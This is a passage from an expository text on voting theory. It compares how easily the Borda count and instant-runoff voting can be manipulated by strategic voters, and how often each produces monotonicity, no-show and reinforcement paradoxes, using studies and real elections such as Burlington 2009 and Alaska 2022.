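Alaska's special election in August 2022 was a case of this kind. Mary Peltola won, and Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, came third. Begich had 5,163 fewer first-place votes than Sarah Palin, so about 2,600 of the Palin supporters who ranked him second could have elected him by putting him first. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) gives Begich a lead of nearly 25,000 Borda points over Peltola on the same ballots, when unranked candidates share the points left over on each ballot. Peltola's supporters could not have overcome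 that lead by burying Begich, because the points would have gone to Palin and elected her. To elect Peltola, about 24,700 voters would have had to act together, with most of them burying Begich and at least 1,700 of Palin's supporters moving Peltola into first place.

On these ballots, as in the twelve-voter example, instant-runoff voting was more open to manipulation than the Borda count. Voters can also try a riskier strategy under instant-runoff voting by supporting a weak candidate so that their favourite faces an easier opponent in the final round. This strategy relies on the cases in which more support makes a candidate lose.

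### Does it help if manipulation is hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a rule open to insincere voting in principle might still be safe in practice if computing a useful false ballot took too long. The Borda count lacks this protection against a single voter who knows the other ballots. To elect a particular candidate, the voter puts that candidate first, then ranks the others by their points on the other ballots, from fewest to most. This gives the strongest rivals the least help, so if this ballot doesn't elect the candidate, no other ballot can.

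For example, suppose that one voter ranks a, b, c, d and two others rank c, b, d, a. Honest voting elects c with 7 points, ahead of b with 6. The first voter can elect b instead by submitting b, a, d, c, which raises b to 7 points and lowers c to 6. This ballot combines compromising (moving b above a) with burying (moving c below d).

Instant-runoff voting looked much safer by this standard. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that deciding whether one voter can elect a chosen candidate is NP-complete. The problem is hard because any change to the ballot may alter the order of elimination, and therefore all later transfers.

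The contrast between the two rules is weaker for groups of voters. In 2011 two teams, Davies and colleagues and Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, proved that Borda manipulation is also NP-hard when just two voters work together. The two voters have to divide their points so that no rival receives too many, which resembles packing objects of different sizes into bins. Freeman and colleagues cite these results in observing that scoring rules such as the Borda count are easy to manipulate in some precise computational senses but not others.

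This kind of hardness gives elections very little protection, because it describes how computing time grows in the worst cases as candidates are added. With five candidates, a computer can try all 120 rankings. Even with many candidates, quick approximate methods may work on most sets of ballots. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tested two such methods, based on packing and scheduling problems, before it was known exactly how hard the Borda count is to manipulate. In many elections the methods quickly found the best possible manipulation, and the paper concluded that the rule provides "little defense" against groups. The 2011 proofs showed that these methods cannot always succeed, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, but did not show that they usually fail.

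### How often could a group gain?

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules on simulated elections with three candidates. They used two sets of survey data, two models that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions, and two models that generate rankings at random. In each election, they checked whether the voters who preferred a losing candidate to the winner could elect that candidate through any change to their ballots. Apart from dictatorships, instant-runoff voting and a variant of it were the most resistant to insincere voting, and the results were similar across all six sources.

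The variant, called Condorcet-Hare, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that for nearly every rule they studied, adding a provision to elect the Condorcet winner never makes a non-manipulable election manipulable. But it can change the kind of manipulation that works. In the twelve-voter example, Condorcet-Hare elects C, so A's supporters no longer need to compromise. If one of B's four supporters submits B, A, C, however, A and C tie head to head at 6 votes each. No candidate then beats both rivals, so the rule uses instant-runoff voting and elects B. Burying works here because Condorcet-Hare, unlike instant-runoff voting, does not satisfy later-no-harm.

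Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, measured resistance to insincere voting by groups, using two collections of preference profiles based on real data. One contains 11,215 profiles, made by slightly altering 2,243 sets of Netflix ratings. The other contains 10,044 profiles, made the same way from ballots that FairVote collected from 162 political elections. In 95.87 percent of the Netflix profiles and 96.30 percent of the FairVote profiles, no group could benefit its members by voting insincerely under instant-runoff voting.

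Most of this resistance comes from what Durand calls a *Super Condorcet Winner*, a candidate with more than an average share of first places whichever rivals we remove. Such a candidate has more than half the first places against any single rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. Suppose x is such a candidate and a group wants to elect y instead. Everyone in the group prefers y to x, so their sincere ballots don't count for x while y is in the race. Changing those ballots therefore cannot reduce x's total in those rounds. Since x's total stays above the average, x cannot be eliminated while y remains.

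Such a candidate existed in 94.05 percent of the Netflix profiles and 96.20 percent of the FairVote profiles. The twelve-voter example has no such candidate, because C, the Condorcet winner, gets less than a third of the first-place votes when all three candidates run.

In a later paper, Durand (2026), *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, the same approach covers nearly all the standard rules for ranked ballots. The model assumes that a certain share of voters hold the same ranking and that everyone else's ranking is random. For each rule, there is a threshold. In a large electorate, some group can almost always manipulate the result if the share is below the threshold, and almost never if it is above. With m candidates, the threshold is (m − 2)/(m + 1) for the Borda count and zero for instant-runoff voting:

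| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ranked Pairs | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

An electorate of 48 voters shows where the Borda count's first figure comes from. Suppose 12 of them, a quarter, share the ranking x, y, z, and the other 36 divide equally among all six rankings. Honest voting gives x 60 points, y 48 and z 36. Eighteen voters prefer y to x. If they all submit y, z, x, then x and y tie at 54 points each. y would win if the shared group were slightly smaller, and x would win if it were slightly larger. This threshold of a quarter rises with the number of candidates because each extra candidate lets voters rank x further below y.

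The model is simple, but with five candidates its predicted order of the rules closely matches the observed order in both collections of real data. The two main exceptions do not involve the Borda count or instant-runoff voting. In the Netflix profiles, groups could manipulate instant-runoff voting less than 12 percent of the time for every number of candidates from three to eleven. The Borda count was more vulnerable, and the gap widened as the number of candidates increased.

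The model has one leading opinion and random disagreement around it, so in a large electorate it practically never produces an election with two strong camps and a compromise candidate between them, which is the kind in which instant-runoff voting is most vulnerable. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems and also found instant-runoff voting and its variants generally the most resistant, but noted that this seemed not to hold when voters' preferences fitted a line. The low rates in the real data are therefore reassuring mainly for elections like those in the collections, most of which had a candidate with broad support and many first-place votes.

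Fox and Bruyns examined particular strategies in 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023. They recounted the ballots under several versions of the Borda count, which differ in how they treat candidates whom a voter leaves unranked. Then they checked whether some group could have elected a candidate it preferred by ranking fewer candidates or by compromising:

| Treatment of unranked candidates | Ranking fewer candidates works | Compromising works |
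|---|---|---|
| They get no points | 46.6% | 10% |
| They share the points left over | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| They get no points, and a shorter ballot gives fewer points to everyone | never | 20.4% |

The first version gives voters an obvious reason to list only their favourite, and if everyone did so, it would become plurality rule. The third version removes that incentive but penalises voters with no opinion on some candidates. Fox and Bruyns did not count burying, so these figures leave out the Borda count's most distinctive weakness.

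For comparison, compromising would have worked under instant-runoff voting in 3.8 percent of elections in the earlier survey by Graham-Squire and McCune. The difference between the two sets of elections probably favours the Borda count, because the earlier survey left out elections with a first-round majority, in which compromising can never work under instant-runoff voting. But all these voters knew that instant-runoff voting would decide the result, and they might have ranked the candidates differently under a Borda count.

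### What one voter can do

A single ballot almost never changes the winner of an election with thousands of voters. It may do so in a committee, but the voter rarely knows exactly how the others will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much this uncertainty matters by training more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to choose one voter's ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

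Each network received the voter's own preferences and one of six kinds of information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each candidate first or which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. The researchers then measured the voter's average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference between that voter's best and worst candidates.

The Borda count was highly manipulable even by networks given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Instant-runoff voting was much more resistant under limited information, but a voter who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by manipulating it. Its resistance therefore depends partly on voters not knowing how others will vote. A network given only the winner of an honest vote could still achieve 30 to 40 percent of the fully informed voter's gain under instant-runoff voting. The same information was nearly useless or even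 harmful for manipulating Split Cycle and Minimax, a rule that picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. These two Condorcet methods were the least manipulable overall.

The experiment also confirms that computational hardness offers limited protection against manipulation. Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but networks still learned to manipulate it profitably in two of the three models used to generate the elections.

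The Borda count does better than instant-runoff voting on the most a false ballot can achieve. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot are needed to guarantee that voter a result at least as good as the best lie. The number is m − 2 under the Borda count, where m is the number of candidates. Under instant-runoff voting with n voters, it can be as high as n − 1.

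An example with 101 voters and four candidates, adapted from theirs, shows the difference:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 25 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 25 | Y, Z, W, X |
| 49 | Z, Y, X, W |

Both rules elect Z, whom the first voter likes least. Under the Borda count, Z leads Y by 225 points to 224. Under instant-runoff voting, W drops out first and the first voter's ballot passes to X, who then has 26 votes to Y's 25. Y drops out next, and Z wins. If the first voter submits Y, W, X, Z instead, Y wins under both rules.

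Under the Borda count, two extra copies of the honest ballot would also elect Y, because each adds one point to Y's total and none to Z's. Under instant-runoff voting, Z still wins with 23 extra copies, and the voter would need 100 extra copies to be certain of a better result than the false ballot gives. The false ballot has such a large effect because it reverses a close elimination and redirects 25 other ballots.

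The Borda figure follows from the limit on burying. An honest ballot that ranks y directly above z gives y a one-point lead over z. A false ballot can give y a lead of at most m − 1 points, which has the same effect as adding m − 2 honest ballots to the voter's own. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters equally and gives every candidate a way to win can guarantee a lower figure for electorates of every size.

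This result is consistent with the evidence on frequency. The Borda count offers many opportunities to manipulate, each with the effect of a limited number of votes. Instant-runoff voting offers fewer, but some have as much effect as the votes of a large part of the electorate. Frequency is probably the more useful measure for a public election, because a single voter can almost never identify the rare ballot that would reverse an elimination.

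### Information and coordination

When critics objected that people could vote insincerely, Borda replied that he had "intended for only honest men" to use his method (quoted by Holliday and colleagues from Duncan Black). This is a weak defence of a rule for contested elections, because such a rule cannot be restricted to honest voters. The members of parliament in Kiribati who insincerely ranked popular candidates low had strong political reasons to do so.

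A better reply is that successful manipulation requires information and coordination. Studies of manipulation by groups usually assume that the members know all the other ballots, can agree on a plan and face no response from their opponents. Fox and Bruyns give an example from the 2021 election in Minneapolis's Ward 2. Under one version of the Borda count, Yusra Arab beats Cam Gordon by 949 points. There were 1,589 voters who preferred Gordon to Arab but ranked somebody else first, and if 950 of them had moved Gordon to the top, he would have won. But these voters had different favourites, and many ranked Gordon only third, so persuading most of them to make the same change would have been very difficult.

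Parties that try to organise such a change may also lose support. Berker and colleagues mention Australian parties whose voters punished them for issuing tactical how-to-vote cards. Voters who misjudge the race can get a worse result than they would have by voting honestly, as B's supporters would if they buried C in the twelve-voter example.

The measured opportunities matter despite these obstacles. Durand points out that even an unused opportunity can cause regret after an election, when honest voters discover that they could have had a better result. This may weaken their trust in the outcome. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that habitual compromising under plurality rule makes it very hard for a third party to challenge the two main ones. They consider the long-term effects of burying less well understood, because the common rules for filling a single office do not encourage it.

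The two strategies also differ in who has a reason to organise them. Under the Borda count, a candidate can tell supporters to put the main rival last. This instruction is simple, and supporters give up nothing they care about by following it. Under instant-runoff voting, supporters usually need to compromise by abandoning their own candidate, who has little reason to suggest it. In Alaska, about 2,600 Palin voters could have elected Begich by abandoning her, but Palin's campaign was the one best placed to reach them.

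## When can more support make a candidate lose?

Under instant-runoff voting, extra support can make a winning candidate lose by changing which rival they face in the last round. With three candidates, this can happen only if the candidate eliminated first has more than a quarter of the first-choice votes and would beat the winner head to head. Such elections are common in some models but uncommon in real ballot records. Under the Borda count, extra support cannot make a winner lose.

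### Raising the winner

A rule satisfies *monotonicity* if raising the winner on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes that candidate lose. Under the Borda count, a candidate who moves up a ballot gains one point for each rival passed, each of those rivals loses one point, and no other score changes. A winner who moves up gains points while no rival does, so that candidate still wins.

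An election with 17 voters shows that instant-runoff voting violates monotonicity:

| Voters | Original ballot | New ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

On the original ballots, C has the fewest first places and drops out. All five of C's ballots pass to A, who beats B by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two voters in the last row decide that they like A best and move A to the top:

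| Candidate | Original first places | Original last round | New first places | New last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | out |
| C | 5 | out | 5 | 9 |

A now has two more first places than before, but loses. Both votes came from B, so B is eliminated instead of C, and A faces C in the final round rather than B, whom A could beat. B's four remaining supporters all prefer C to A, so C wins by 9 to 8. C would also have beaten A by 9 to 8 on the original ballots, but was eliminated before the final round. The Borda count elects A both times, and A's lead over B grows from one point to five.

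Instant-runoff voting can still meet the positive responsiveness condition in Maskin's theorem, because Maskin applies the condition only when every voter ranks one of the same two candidates first. More support can make a candidate lose once a third candidate has enough first-place votes to survive a round.

The same example in reverse shows that a candidate can win by losing support. If the new ballots were the real ones, A would lose to C, but would win if two of A's eight supporters moved A down to second place. Graham-Squire and McCune found such a case in a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen dropped out, and Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. If 800 voters who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had swapped the two, Melgar would have dropped out and Engardio would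 have beaten Nguyen by six votes. With fewer than 798 such swaps, Melgar would have stayed in the race, and with more than 802, Engardio would no longer have beaten Nguyen.

### Why other runoffs have the same fault

John H. Smith proved in 1973 that no runoff scoring rule is monotonic, whatever points it awards, so more support can also make a candidate lose under Baldwin's rule and Coombs' rule.

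Suppose a large electorate divides evenly among three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate holds each place equally often, so all three have the same score under any system that awards points by rank. Yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A small number of extra ballots can put A ahead on points and leave C just behind B without overturning any of these majorities. C, with the fewest points, then drops out, and A beats B. Now suppose some of the extra voters who ranked B directly above A move A above B, in places where the swap lowers B's score. B falls behind C and drops out, and C beats A.

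Even the Borda count loses its monotonicity when it becomes a way of choosing whom to eliminate, as in Baldwin's rule. Here are 13 voters:

| Voters | Original ballot | New ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

The original Borda scores are 14 for A, 13 for B and 12 for C, so C drops out and A beats B 8 to 5. On the new ballots, A has 16 points, C has 12 and B has 11, so B drops out and C beats A 7 to 6. An ordinary Borda count would elect A on both sets of ballots.

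These rules satisfy bottom independence because they eliminate the lowest candidate and start again, but the same procedure means that extra support can make a candidate lose. The Kemeny rule avoids this fault. It satisfies bottom independence without rounds of elimination, and it is monotonic. When a voter raises the winner past one rival, every ranking with the winner on top gains one agreement with the ballots and no ranking gains more than one, so a ranking with the winner on top is still the best.

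### Better off at home

Under instant-runoff voting, voters can also get a worse result by voting honestly than by staying home, which theorists call the *no-show paradox*. In the twelve-voter example, B wins, and the five voters who rank A, C, B get their last choice. If three of them stay home, A has two first places, C has three and B has four. A drops out, both of A's ballots pass to C, and C beats B by 5 to 4. The three absent voters prefer this result because they rank C above B.

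*Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) describes a 2017 by-election for a council seat in Perth. The last three candidates were Leitch with 1,883 votes, Coates with 1,762 and Barrett with 1,733. Barrett was eliminated, and Coates beat Leitch by 2,381 to 2,227. Leitch had 620 first-choice voters who ranked Barrett second and Coates last. If 151 of them had stayed at home, Leitch would have been eliminated by one vote and Barrett would have beaten Coates. The same election violates monotonicity, because if 151 people who voted only for Leitch had instead ranked Coates first and Leitch second, Coates would have lost to Barrett.

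This cannot happen under the Borda count if voters rank every candidate. A ballot that ranks x above y gives x more points than y, so casting it can never help y overtake x. However, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates and enough voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives people a better result if they stay at home. Someone who rejects instant-runoff voting for this reason therefore has to reject those rules as well.

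### Winning both districts and losing the election

A third failure, the *reinforcement paradox*, occurs when two districts elect the same candidate but the combined electorate elects someone else. This happens with the two thirteen-voter districts in the discussion of quasi-reinforcement. B won both, but C dropped out first in one district and A in the other.

According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, if both districts eliminate the candidates in the same order, the combined electorate must elect their common winner, so the paradox cannot occur. It also cannot occur when one candidate has more than half the first places overall. That candidate wins the combined election and has a majority in at least one district however we divide the voters, so the districts cannot both elect someone else.

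Borda points add up across districts, so if x has the most points in both the north and the south, x has the most points in the city. This also makes the count easier to run, since each polling place can report one total per candidate. Under instant-runoff voting, officials have to combine the rankings themselves before they know whom to eliminate. Young's theorem on consistency implies that Condorcet methods are also open to the paradox.

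### Why close three-way races are vulnerable

Suppose W wins an instant-runoff election, R is the runner-up and T comes third. Extra support can hurt W only if it pushes R below T while W still has less than half the votes. R and T then have more than half between them, and T has more than R, so T has more than a quarter. Raising W cannot give T any first-place votes, so T had more than a quarter from the start, and so did W and R, who were ahead of T.

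T must also beat W head to head, or W would win the new last round as well. So in a three-candidate race, extra support can never hurt a winner who is also the Condorcet winner.

The twelve-voter example narrowly fails the first requirement, because C has exactly a quarter of the first places. A would fall below C only if three of A's five supporters moved B to the top, but B would then have seven of the twelve votes and win outright.

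A loser can win by losing support only if the third candidate starts with more than a sixth of the first places. The loser must give the third candidate enough votes to overtake the original winner, while keeping enough to stay ahead of the winner as well. The winner is then last of the three, with less than a third of the first places. Since the loser started with less than half, the third candidate must have started with more than a sixth.

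### Estimates from models

In 1996, Dominique Lepelley, Frédéric Chantreuil and Sven Berg made one of the early estimates of how often more support could cause the winner of a three-candidate election to lose. Their figures ranged from 1.76 to 4.51 percent, depending on how they assumed people vote.

Later work focused on close races and found much higher rates. Ornstein and Norman (2014) used a spatial model in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting* and put the rate at 15 percent or more for competitive elections. Nagel (2013) reports in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman* that the model has two issues and three candidates who adapt their positions, and that its results range from 0.7 to 51 percent. McCune and Graham-Squire associate the highest figure with virtual ties among the three candidates.

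Supporters of instant-runoff voting had argued that such failures were possible in theory but highly unlikely in practice. Miller (2017), in *Closeness matters*, tested this claim by working out the exact conditions for a failure with three candidates. According to McCune and Graham-Squire, he estimated that failures occur in 1.4 percent of elections in general and about a third of extremely close ones.

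The models' results differ mostly because the models differ in how often three candidates finish close together. In one common model, every voter picks a ranking at random, so a large electorate divides almost evenly among the candidates and nearly every simulated election is a close three-way race. Real elections usually have a clear leader or a weak third candidate.

### What the ballot records show

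Graham-Squire and McCune looked for these failures in their 182 American elections without a first-round majority, and in 1,079 Scottish council elections from 2012 to 2022, all but 30 of which filled more than one seat:

| Failure | American elections | Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|
| More support would make a winner lose | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Less support would make a loser win | 1.1% | 1.6% |
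| Staying at home would help some voters | 0.5% | 3.6% |

These are minimum figures, because a program has to search for a set of ballots that produces the failure and may miss one. McCune and Graham-Squire also checked the round-by-round totals of all the Scottish elections by hand. They found no more cases and believe they have nearly all of them.

The American percentages are based on very few failures. More support could have hurt the winner in Burlington in 2009, in Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021 and in Alaska's special election of August 2022. Oakland's 2022 school board race, which was not among the 182, is a fourth case. An earlier search of 135 elections in California and Burlington found only the Burlington failure. The rate depends heavily on which elections are counted: that one failure is 0.7 percent of all 135, 2.7 percent of the 37 that went to a second round, and 7.7 percent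 of the 13 competitive races with three candidates. The last figure is the most relevant to a city that expects three strong parties, but it is based on a single failure.

The Scottish figures are less useful for judging single-winner elections, because filling several seats allows kinds of failure that can't occur when filling one. In a 2017 Shetland council election, one candidate had exactly the 299 votes needed for a seat. If one of the candidate's supporters had stayed at home, the candidate would have won the seat one round later, the transfers would have changed, and the supporter's second choice would have won a seat instead of their fifth choice. This kind of failure can't happen with only one seat, because there is no surplus to transfer.

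The reinforcement paradox looks very common or very rare depending on which divisions of the electorate count. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* covers 416 American and Scottish elections and ballots from the American Psychological Association, each reduced to its last three candidates. In 103 of them, or 24.8 percent, the ballots can be divided into two groups so that a candidate who lost the election wins in both. One was the 2023 election in Ward 7 of Minneapolis, where the third candidate had only 3.6 percent of first-place votes and the winner was also the Condorcet winner.

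A division of this kind may group voters who have nothing in common, so the losing candidate has little reason to complain. Divisions along precinct boundaries are more meaningful, and they produced the paradox in only 9 of 304 elections. In Oakland's school board race, Nick Resnick won in the two northernmost precincts and in the rest of the district, but lost the election. Earlier models that combined two randomly drawn electorates gave a rate as low as 0.02 percent.

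### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, adopted instant-runoff voting for mayor in 2005 and used it for the second time in 2009. The main candidates were the incumbent Bob Kiss, a Progressive, the Republican Kurt Wright, the Democrat Andy Montroll and an independent, Dan Smith. Wright led the first round with 2,951 votes, followed by Kiss with 2,585, Montroll with 2,063 and Smith with 1,306. After Smith and the minor candidates had dropped out, the ballots stood as follows, in figures that differ from the official count by a few votes:

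| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | | 1,289 | 3,297 |
| Kiss | | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner. In head-to-head comparisons on the same ballots, he beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Wright was a spoiler, since Montroll would have won if Wright had not run.

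Wright, Kiss and Montroll each had more than a quarter of the remaining votes, and Montroll, in third place, could beat Kiss, the winner, head to head, so the conditions for a monotonicity failure were present. If 450 people who voted only for Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second to Wright had put Kiss first, Kiss would have risen to 3,732 votes and Wright would have fallen to 2,547, seven fewer than Montroll. Wright would then have been eliminated, and Kiss would have lost to Montroll by 3,927 votes to 4,067, despite having 750 more first-place votes than when he won.

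Burlington did not have a no-show paradox. If 744 of the voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third had stayed home, Wright would have been eliminated, but Montroll would have lacked their votes in the last round and Kiss would still have won by 3,477 to 3,323.

In March 2010, Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting by 3,972 votes to 3,669. Some observers saw the vote as a verdict on Kiss, who was by then unpopular over the finances of the city's telecommunications company, but those who had gathered signatures for the repeal said they objected to the voting system. The repeal passed in only two of the seven wards, but by wide margins in areas where Wright had been strong.

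The replacement would not have elected Montroll either. It required a separate runoff between the top two if nobody reached 40 percent, so the same voters would have elected Kiss over Wright. It is also not monotonic, because first-place votes decide who reaches the runoff. Burlington later returned to instant-runoff voting, adopting it for the city council in 2021, by 64 percent to 36, and extending it to the mayor's office in time for the 2024 election.

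### What the Borda count does with the same ballots

Fox and Bruyns recounted their 421 American elections under the three versions of the Borda count compared earlier and two others that widen the point gaps between places near the top of the ballot. None of the five versions can violate monotonicity or reward people for staying at home, even when ballots are incomplete. All five elect Montroll in Burlington.

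But the versions of the Borda count have other failures, most of them more frequent than under instant-runoff voting. Depending on the version, the Condorcet winner lost in 2.6 to 5.5 percent of the elections that had one, and spoilers affected 3.3 to 9.6 percent of the elections tested for them. For instant-runoff voting, Graham-Squire and McCune found that the Condorcet winner lost in 1.1 percent and spoilers affected 1.6 percent. As with compromising, the difference between the two sets of elections probably biases this comparison in favour of the Borda count.

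Under the Borda count, a candidate can lose even when most voters rank them first. In a 2022 race for Alaska's House of Representatives, Sarah Vance had 52 percent of the first places, yet two of the five versions of the count elect Louis Flora. Such results were rare, and no version produced more than three. One was in a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, with only two candidates. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358, but one version elects Thomas by 30,286 points to 30,226. That version gives a point to a candidate whom a voter ranks last and none to a candidate whom the voter leaves out, and more of Thomas's supporters had listed only their favourite. A city could avoid this result by giving no points to a candidate who is ranked last or left out.

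Fox and Bruyns point out that monotonicity failures under instant-runoff voting were more frequent than majority defeats under three of their versions of the Borda count. But majority defeats are easier to see, because anyone can tell from the result that a candidate with a majority of first places lost. Detecting a monotonicity failure requires considering ballots that nobody cast, and researchers needed computers to find most of the known cases.

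### Does it matter if nobody can foresee it?

FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* argues that the failure matters little, and that it is far more important that instant-runoff voting elects majority winners and satisfies later-no-harm. Graham-Squire and McCune argue more specifically that to exploit a failure, a group would have to predict the order of elimination and move the right number of votes, which they consider an absurd strategy. They think monotonicity failures are undesirable but "become offensive only in hindsight". The San Francisco case supports them, since nobody could plan for between 798 and 802 voters to swap two candidates.

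*Anomalies of Instant Runoff Voting* calls violations of monotonicity a minor nuisance, because voters can hardly predict or use them, but treats no-show paradoxes as "alarms" that the count has eliminated a very clear Condorcet winner. This fairly describes the twelve-voter example, where some voters could stay home and thereby elect C, who beats both rivals head to head. It fits Burlington less well, because the count there eliminated the Condorcet winner without producing a no-show paradox.

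Fox and Bruyns reply that more support can make a candidate lose without anyone planning it, because debates, endorsements and scandals move votes in every campaign. In Alaska, if a good final week for Peltola had persuaded 6,000 people who voted only for Palin to rank Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Peltola would have lost to Begich. Perhaps the reverse happened, and 6,000 people who had meant to rank Peltola first and Palin second turned against Peltola at the last moment and voted only for Palin. Peltola would then have won because she lost their support, and the ballots could not show it.

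This reply succeeds against the argument about strategy. A failure that voters cannot exploit is a poor tool for manipulation, but it can still make a candidate lose after winning over a rival's supporters, even when those supporters vote sincerely. The reply does not show that failures are common, however, and in most races more support can only help a candidate.

A winner who would have lost with more votes has no complaint. McCune and Graham-Squire suggest that the injured party is the losing candidate who would have won if the winner had been more popular. In Burlington that was Montroll, who could have become mayor by persuading some of Wright's supporters to back Kiss. But Montroll had a simpler complaint, that most voters with a preference between him and Kiss preferred him. In any three-candidate election where more support would make the winner lose, the candidate who would win instead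 has this simpler complaint too, because that candidate must beat the winner head to head.

The strongest reason to care about rare failures is that losers have to accept the result. Atkinson and Ganz, in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, note that many experts dismiss instant-runoff voting entirely because it violates monotonicity. Graham-Squire and McCune, who think the failures matter little in practice, still cite Burlington's repeal as evidence that one bad election can have large consequences. They add that a failure would matter much more in Maine's vote for president than in a Minneapolis council race. A low average failure rate would do little to help officials defend such a result to voters who could show from the published ballots that their candidate would have won if some supporters had ranked the candidate lower, or that they would have got a result they preferred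 by not voting.
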